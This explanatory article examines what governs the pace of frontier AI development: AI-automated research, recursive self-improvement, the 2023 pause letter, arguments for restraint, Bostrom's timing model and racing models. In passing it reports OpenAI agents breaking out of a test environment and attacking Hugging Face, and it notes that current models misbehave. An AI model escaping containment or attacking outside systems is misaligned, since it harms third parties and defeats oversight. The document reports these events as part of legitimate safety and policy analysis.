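# What sets the pace of advanced AI development: restraint, accidents or competition

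## What "pace" means and what drives it

The pace of AI development is the speed at which the most capable AI systems improve. A few companies build those systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and people in the field use the word "frontier" for both the best existing models and the companies that make them. The pace matters because safety research and lawmaking need time to catch up with each new level of ability, but slowing down delays the benefits of better systems. It became a public issue in 2026, as AI models did more of the work of building their successors and the heads of rival companies began to say they would like to go slower.

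Pace is easiest to define as a date. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when AIs above a stated level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction. By this definition, a slowdown has worked if models that would have reached some level in March reach it in September instead, regardless of how many people signed a letter asking for it.

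Measuring pace requires a scale of capability as well as dates. One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many tests. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best models have gained 14 points a year on it since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year.

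Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on levels of loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve and assessed the idea. Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and science problems and is rewarded for success. A company could therefore make its models more capable without lowering their loss. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to this second stage.

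### What a company can slow

A company can slow its training of stronger models, its internal use of them, or their release to customers. Only slowing training directly affects the pace of development. Slowing internal use affects it indirectly, mainly by slowing the AI research that leads to the next model. A company can delay release for months without affecting pace if its staff use the finished model in the meantime to build its successor.

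Outsiders mostly see released models, so they can easily misjudge the pace of development. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that, based on Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that its rate of progress has barely changed, apart from one jump. That argument fails when the unreleased models are included.

Conversely, a company could stop training and use all its chips to serve customers, which is one of the options that Lifland and colleagues suggest a government could impose. Another of their options would limit only internal use, by letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Training, serving customers and internal use draw on much the same stock of chips, so how a company divides its computing power is a fair guide to what it is slowing. Anthropic's *Measurements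 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish that division, along with how much of their research is done by AI and how well people oversee the agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves.

### What sets the speed when nobody holds back

Computing power, or "compute", is the easiest input for outsiders to measure. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020 the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Companies can make up the difference only for a while, by using a larger share of their chips for a single training run and running it for longer.

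The second input is better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, as Epoch AI explains in its account of the index. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so researchers at Anthropic have called such discoveries "compute multipliers". Multiplying the compute used in training by these multipliers gives "effective compute", a rough proxy for capability.

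Epoch AI describes AI progress as dominated by scale, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Kaplan has the real numbers, though only for one company, and they should lower confidence in trend lines drawn by outsiders. His figures are also a problem for any agreement that relies on monitoring the largest clusters of chips, as the forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work.

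The third input is research labour, and AI has begun to supply a good deal of it. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) put the company's use of agents in mid-August at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates vary widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

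The 46% is a share of the work researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't directly measure how much faster AI development as a whole is moving. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers because the tasks that are hard to automate become the new bottleneck. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced in August.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. On the narrow task of speeding up the code that trains a small model, Claude went from a threefold speedup in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude remains much weaker at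 choosing which problems to work on.

### How much faster research has become

To get from busy agents to actual pace takes a model of how the inputs combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this one, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes people and AI, and research compute means the chips that run experiments. Ten times the labour with the same chips gives about three and a half times the progress (10^0.55). The gain is less than tenfold because researchers spend time waiting for experiments.

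The best outside evidence on the result is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal benchmark scores, compute and staffing data, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

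The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold if the comparison includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

If the doubling is real and AI caused it, AI's effect on researchers must be much bigger than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of this effect. Capability growth depends partly on training compute, whose growth did not speed up, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the overall doubling, say two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure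 needed today to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and that counting those chips brings AI's own share of the acceleration below half. METR ruled out training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments, so both claims can hold. Part of the dispute is about how to count the extra chips, since on Tadepalli's account AI made them worth buying. The dispute also has a practical side, because if the speedup depends on research compute, limiting that compute could slow it.

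The other objection is more fundamental. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index also roughly doubled once, in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause. The cause then was reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 looks much the same, so it may be the same advance arriving later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. The public evidence suggests that Anthropic sped up, probably by a lot, and that AI contributed substantially, though how much is unsettled.

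### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then build even better ones. Anthropic defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

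The loop starts with a model writing code and running experiments. Some experiments turn up better training methods, which the company uses to train a new model. The new model is better at research than the old one, so the next round takes less time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Four rounds then take 22.5 months instead of 48. Suppose also that one company leads another by three months. At the start that is a quarter of a round, which hardly matters. By the fourth round, which takes six weeks, three months is enough for more than two new generations of models. Safety testers who need two months per model have ample time at first, but by the fourth round the next model arrives before they finish. A delay would then help the testers more than it would have at the start, but it would also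 put a company that delayed alone further behind its competitors.

In practice, rounds may not shrink like this. Chips and electricity could run short, the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI speeds up the search, or more training might not produce the judgment of a great researcher. Anthropic lists such barriers but thinks a stall is unlikely. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra's headline extrapolation, which she calls naive, has superintelligence arriving within a year if the acceleration compounds.

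Some researchers hope the same loop will speed up work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions and values. Others fear alignment will not keep up, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### Restraint, accidents and competition

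Restraint means developing AI more slowly than one could, whether one does so alone or under an agreement or law. It can be a pause, which completely stops a stated activity for a time, or pacing, which slows development so that safety work can keep up.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, says safe AI development depends on three factors. Safety progress is the ability to make each new level of capability safe, risk evaluation is the ability to tell how dangerous the next step would be, and capability restraint is the ability to hold back when that step would be too dangerous. Safety progress takes time, even if AI does most of the work, and restraint provides that time when capabilities would otherwise advance faster than safety. Without risk evaluation, nobody knows when restraint is needed.

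Carlsmith also separates restraint that one developer can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together. A company with a lead can "burn" it, spending the time on safety without falling behind, but a four-month lead gives it four months at most. A company can also drop out of the race, but the companies still in it continue to create the danger.

An accident is an unintended harmful event caused by an AI system or by the way people built or tested it. Accidents slow development when they frighten a company or a government into stopping something. Competition between companies or between states mostly speeds development up. It leads to racing, which is developing as fast as possible to keep a rival from getting ahead. Money adds to the pressure. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both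 preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

These forces affect each other. An accident can lead to restraint. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. But if a rival keeps training during such a pause, it can reach the next level of capability on its original schedule, and the frontier as a whole loses little or no time. Martin compares the position of Anthropic and OpenAI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

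To judge how much time any such episode gained, we need to know who slowed what, for how long, and what ended the slowdown. It is easy to misjudge what was slowed. When OpenAI restricted work on its strongest model in August, for example, its researchers moved most of the idle computing power to other models. The reason a pause ends matters because stopping until new safeguards are ready achieves something different from stopping until a competitor starts to catch up.

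## The 2023 pause letter and the arguments about slowing down

In March 2023 more than a thousand people in and around the technology industry signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if companies could not arrange it quickly. Work on existing models could continue.

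During the six months, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile set up AI regulators, start tracking large pools of computing power and put public money into safety research.

Fortune (2023) reported that the first 1,100 signatories included Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The count later reached 31,810. The Future of Life Institute (2023) explained that some early names were false because the text had leaked before its planned release and someone maliciously added people who had not signed.

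### What the companies did next

No pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT in April that he agreed with parts of the letter but that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Business Insider. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. He also pointed out that OpenAI had studied GPT-4's safety for more than six months between finishing the model and releasing it.

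That last delay affected release, but the signatories wanted to slow training. The remark about GPT-5 matters more, because if the leading company had no plans for a bigger training run in the next six months, a six-month ban on such runs might have delayed very little.

Fortune (2023) reported that Musk, who had signed the letter, told a Paris technology conference in June that he had never thought anyone would agree to the pause and had only wanted to put his view on record. Liang, a commentator at the trade newspaper Digitimes, writes that Musk quietly registered his own AI company, xAI, while publicly calling for a pause. According to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), Musk said he joined the race because a pause did not "seem realistic", so he might as well be the one to win.

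In May 2023, Altman and other industry leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed a one-sentence, 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (Fortune, 2023), but it did not call for a slowdown.

Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the effort as the institute's president, said in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had not expected an immediate pause either. He wanted people to be able to say that AI might be moving too fast without looking like cranks, and he counted the Senate hearings that followed as a success. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reports that he blamed competition for the lack of a pause.

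The letter caused no identifiable delay in AI development. It may have made later restraint easier to discuss, though the main source for that claim is its organiser. By August 2026 the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

### Whether safety work needs more time

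The general case for slowing AI development has three premises: safety work needs time, people can gain that time by holding development back, and they would use it well. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can still oppose slowing down by rejecting any one of them.

Carlsmith defends the need for time with a hypothetical case in which developers cannot make the next generation of AI safe before they build it, and that generation could kill or disempower everyone. An opponent of restraint who admits that such cases are realistic is, in effect, planning to die if one occurs. The argument supports having the ability to stop, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", in case the evidence gets worse, but it doesn't show that anyone should stop today.

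Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, and Amodei now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

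A pause gives researchers more time to study the models that exist when it begins. A six-month pause in 2023 would have meant six more months of experiments on GPT-4, while one in 2026 would mean six more months with agents that have already broken out of a test environment.

But the 2023 signatories wanted the time for more than experiments. Tegmark told Albergotti that pausing ever larger models was meant to let policymaking catch up, and he wanted an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Legislators can draft an audit requirement without a misbehaving agent to study, so Amodei's objection works much better against a pause for alignment research than against a pause for lawmaking. Amodei was also running one of the companies that the signatories asked to stop.

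Some people go further and say that fast progress is safer. They argue that if safety research is most useful just before a dangerous system arrives, developers should get as close to that system as possible and then stop. This works only if developers can stop at the last moment, when the commercial and military rewards are largest.

### Whether anyone can buy time

Three months before the letter, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared extinction from AI would hardly discuss slowing it. They had spent years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, she wrote, yet they dismissed coordinating a lot of people as too ambitious. Her first guess was that slowing AI was "probably" right, and she wanted the same standard of ambition applied to coordinating people as to designing the machine.

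Her evidence is that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed half a million people a year worldwide. Hardly any countries pursue human cloning or human genetic modification, though these might make them more competitive and no explicit international agreement stops them. Economic forces can also be weak even when nobody is resisting them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

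Not all of this applies to AI. A vaccine trial needs a regulator's permission, and penicillin was neglected rather than restrained. But Grace also identifies the habit of treating every force as either zero or infinite, which has distorted much of the debate. People dismiss a slowdown because it cannot last for ever, or a regulation because it would miss some projects. An eight-month delay still provides extra time, and whether it is enough depends on what has to happen in those months.

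Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected a longer list of technologies that people delayed or never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for some 250 years. In the early 1990s the US military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

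The list refutes the claim that restraint never works, but we can't use it to estimate how often restraint works, because abandoned projects leave few records and are less well remembered than weapons that were built, such as the hydrogen bomb. Even when historians find a case where a state abandoned a weapon, they may wrongly conclude that the weapon was never workable and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas thinks both problems lead us to underestimate restraint.

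There is also a bias in the other direction, because a search for unbuilt technologies will turn up many that were abandoned over cost or office politics. One of Maas's cases is the Soviet Union's early version of an internet, which a committee stopped. He finds only a few cases in which treaties, public opinion or real concern about risk seems to have decided the matter, and those are the precedents that advocates of slowing AI need.

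AI also lacks most of the features that made past restraint easy. States could drop a weapon that was slow and uncertain to develop, yielded no profitable products along the way and was controlled by a single institution. Several companies are developing AI, and they sell products at every step. Maas concludes that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint than they are, which seems about right for a list of this kind.

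Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Grace that slowing down tends to constrain the most careful developers the most. For example, if public pressure led to limits on computing power for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, the limits would apply to companies that talk openly about AGI and employ safety teams. They could miss a company that dismisses the idea of AGI and says it only builds powerful tools. Shah added that a slowdown would also create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and know-how that allows a sudden jump later.

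The objection is strongest against voluntary pauses, since only a company that worries about risk will join one. The 2023 letter didn't test this, because nobody joined the pause. The objection is weaker against a law that applies to every developer above some measured threshold, whatever the developer says about its goals. Carlsmith is more hopeful about such laws within one country than about restraint between countries, though he is still fairly pessimistic about them. Governments already make airlines and nuclear plants prove that they are safe, and he sees no reason to require less of a company that might kill everyone. Shah's problem returns between countries, because there is no world government to bind them all, and Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be wise.

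Whether rival countries would race to build advanced AI depends partly on how they see their incentives. Carlsmith, drawing on Grace, says their situation may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to do what the other does. Many people instead describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. To illustrate the stag hunt, suppose a country thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. It then has reason to rush if its rival is rushing. But if its rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that.

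Restraint can then hold without enforcement, as long as each side expects it of the other. Carlsmith admits that it fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger. The founding of xAI is a small example of how expectations about others' restraint matter. Musk believed in the danger but assumed that others would not stop, so he joined the race.

Even a pause that everyone signs would work for only a limited time. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. At that rate, if the leading developer stopped, a rogue developer with a tenth as much computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth as much in about four and a half. Better algorithms are hard for inspectors to detect because they don't require a large building. Algorithmic progress would probably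 slow during a pause, with fewer people and chips devoted to it, but AI that does research could speed it up again.

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips. Holding it back for decades looks much harder. If that is correct, the argument about slowing down is about a few years, and what people would do with that time matters a great deal.

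### Whether people would use the time well

Most advocates of a slowdown want the time for alignment research. Carlsmith adds that AIs will have to do most of this research, because human specialists are too few and too slow to achieve much in two or three years. A ban that shut down all advanced AI would therefore stop much of the work it was meant to provide time for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, would use the time it gained to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment later. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, the enhanced people would have to come into being, and they would then have to do the research at the speed of biological brains. A restraint of a few years would be too short for this.

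Extra time is also useful only if somebody can decide when to resume development. Carlsmith prefers a standing rule that a developer must show, at each new level of capability, that the next step is safe. He dislikes the idea of a single pause in which researchers solve the problem once and for all. Within one country, a neutral regulator could judge the evidence. If the rule covered rivals such as the United States and China, the judges would see both countries' most valuable secrets, and each country would assume that the other was reading its secrets.

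He also worries that enforcing a slowdown on everyone would concentrate power in one project or one government, and that democracies might give up a lead to authoritarian states. A slowdown could give safety researchers more time but leave people with less freedom afterwards, and he thinks its advocates should not dismiss this.

### Bostrom's timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), tries to quantify some of these trade-offs. It surprised many of his readers, because his earlier work did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject. The paper argues that building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so if a superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, delaying it would also lead to deaths.

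He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

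(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall while people wait. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, and each year some people die who would otherwise have lived to see it. In the basic version the best time to wait is

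t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe from launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of dying is m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Take an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% of its value each year. The best wait is 8.8 years, by which time the risk is down to 32%. Expected remaining life is then about 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. For the same initial risk, other rates of safety progress give these results:

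| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The waits in the table are longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. They are short when it makes almost none, because waiting then gains too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. They are also short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done.

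Bostrom adds that people should wait longer to launch superintelligence if they care less about the distant future or value their thousandth year less than their fortieth. They should usually launch sooner if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer. He also argues that giving extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

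The most important change is to let the rate of safety progress vary. Until AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it and use its abilities in their own work, so Bostrom expects safety progress to be very fast for weeks or months, still fast for about a year, and then subject to diminishing returns. He summarizes the best policy in this version as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many cases it is better to reach AGI sooner than would happen by default, and it is often best to pause for months or a few years after AGI exists and before its full deployment.

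In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers run tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best launch date then depends on the results, so developers should launch early if the tests keep going well and wait if they keep going badly. This approach helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

Amodei has reached a similar position, that developers should not have slowed down in 2023 but should now that the models are worth studying. Both positions depend on developers being able to slow down late. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which a single developer is ahead and spends its lead on safety, since this needs no new means of enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also says that any current lead amounts to a few months. If several companies raced to the stage where a slowdown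 is useful, none of them would have much time to slow down.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause could come too early and lead the public to conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Governments could write rules that add paperwork without reducing the real risks. Development could continue in secret or in less scrupulous countries, or move into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. A temporary ban could become permanent, and enforcing it could require a frightening degree of surveillance.

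One item on the list closely resembles the events of 2023. In it, people call for a pause, nobody listens, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave the warning lose their credibility. The 2023 call did not end that way. Three years later the head of Anthropic was calling for a slowdown, and he cited the 2023 letter as the start of the idea, though he called it mistimed. This is only one case, and it might have gone differently if AI had proved disappointing in the meantime.

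The risk of a permanent ban is harder to test. Bostrom suggests that people may keep putting off a launch as a swimmer puts off getting into cold water, deciding "not today" each time the date arrives. A reader on the forum LessWrong argued that the model itself has this flaw. If it gives a three-year wait today, it will give the same wait next year, because there will always be a living population with decades ahead of it.

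The basic formula does not lead to endless delay. The level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile depends on death rates and the speed of safety progress, not on the starting risk. As long as safety work continues and those rates hold, the launch date stays fixed. The danger of endless delay comes from the people who would apply such a rule.

### Objections to the model

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the prospect of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper a nightmare in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects first that the model counts only people alive today, which is odd from a philosopher who made his name by stressing the vast number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom does say he is leaving future generations for later work, but Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion while still spreading it.

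Bostrom's stated scope partly answers this objection. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and pointing out that other people matter does not refute a model of existing people's interests. But he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical upshot, and readers will take it as advice. They can't work out from his calculation how much that advice would change if future people counted.

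Häggström's other objections apply even within the scope Bostrom chose. He expects ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, well before anyone mentioned 95%. Many of them also care about what happens after their deaths. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before any launch, and Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. The sick have not consented to a delay either, but a delay leaves them with the risks they already had, while a launch would impose a new one on everybody.

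The discussion on LessWrong produced a sharper case, which draws on Bostrom's footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In one deal, everybody faces a 97% chance of death and a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. In another, 97% of people die for certain and the rest live for 1,400 years. The expected number of life-years is the same, so the deals come out equal in the go/no-go calculation. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, yet it is better in one respect, because the survivors could have descendants, whereas the first deal will probably leave nobody alive.

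Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models leave out less. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology advance, even if the numbers match. Both replies are fair, but the critic could make the same comparison with the later models. In the example with 5% safety progress, the launch comes at a risk of 32%, which corresponds to the certain death of about two and a half billion people. The models calculate expected gains correctly from their assumptions, but this doesn't establish whether anyone may take such a gamble on behalf of everyone else.

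Carlsmith disputes Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, which comes from dividing one life by 40 remaining years. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith thinks the higher figure is too high and that the difference matters, though he has not fully worked out why the two differ. Assuming an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, using 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from about 9 years to about 29. Neither rate is quite right, because the people alive today would die at close to the lower rate in the next few years and at higher rates as they aged. The answer within this model therefore lies somewhere in between.

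Including future people lengthens the wait further. Carlsmith calls leaving them out a glaring moral omission. He suggests treating civilisation as a patient with its own risk of death, from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other causes, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. If a safe superintelligence would remove that risk entirely, the same formula gives a wait of about 64 years.

That number assumes that safety research keeps up the same pace for six decades and that a pause holds for as long, so it should not be taken literally. Carlsmith himself argues for a delay of several years. He thinks safety work could easily cut the risk by a percentage point a year at first, which is enough to justify waiting on either way of counting, but he doubts it could keep doing so for decades. He also rejects the view that a delay is worthwhile however small the risk from AI has become, because the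 other dangers continue during the wait.

Bostrom and Carlsmith agree more than the titles of their critics' posts suggest. Both would pause for some years at a late stage if the pause were well run, and both think its value depends on how fast safety improves. They disagree about how much weight to give people who do not exist yet and whether to hurry before the pause.

### Capability and its effects

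All of these arguments assume that what matters is when more capable AI arrives. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) dispute this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

If they are right, a pause at the frontier would do less harm than Bostrom supposes. Hospitals, companies and governments would spend the year absorbing the models they already have, so the benefits might arrive much less than a year late. Bostrom similarly notes that any medical discoveries made by AI just short of AGI would still have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. By the same reasoning, a pause would also do less good, at least against harms such as job losses that spread through ordinary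 use.

The reasoning does not extend to risks that begin inside the laboratories, for which the speed of development still matters directly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, and no customer had to adopt them first. A company that uses its models to build their successors doesn't have to wait for society to reorganise itself either.

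## What models and an experiment say about racing

A company choosing how fast to develop AI has to guess what its competitors will do, while they make the same guess about it. Game theorists study such choices by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Everyone in an equilibrium may still be worse off than if they had all changed their choices together, and much of the work on AI racing is about when that happens.

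### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

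Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and teams don't care who wins when e is 0.

A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. It keeps cutting until the extra danger outweighs the better chance of winning. When teams differ a lot in ability (large µ), cutting corners rarely changes who wins. When they differ little (µ close to 0), winning depends mostly on who cuts safety the most, and in equilibrium the teams take almost no precautions.

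The risk also depends on the number of teams, n, and on what they know. If no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, they all choose a safety level of µ/(en). A team that knows only its own ability x chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. When everyone's ability is public, the ablest team always wins, and it chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. (In each case 1 is the maximum.) With µ = 2 and e = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

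| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. When µ, which measures how much ability matters, is 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

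A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while one that can see a wide gap takes more care. When enmity is high, the harm from the first effect exceeds the benefit from the second, so public information about teams' capabilities is more dangerous than private information. When enmity and µ are both low, public information can be safer.

In this model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that making abilities public is riskier than keeping them private only if small leads usually settle the race. In the case they plot, making abilities public becomes the riskier choice once giving up a tenth of full safety shifts the odds in an even race to about 65 to 35.

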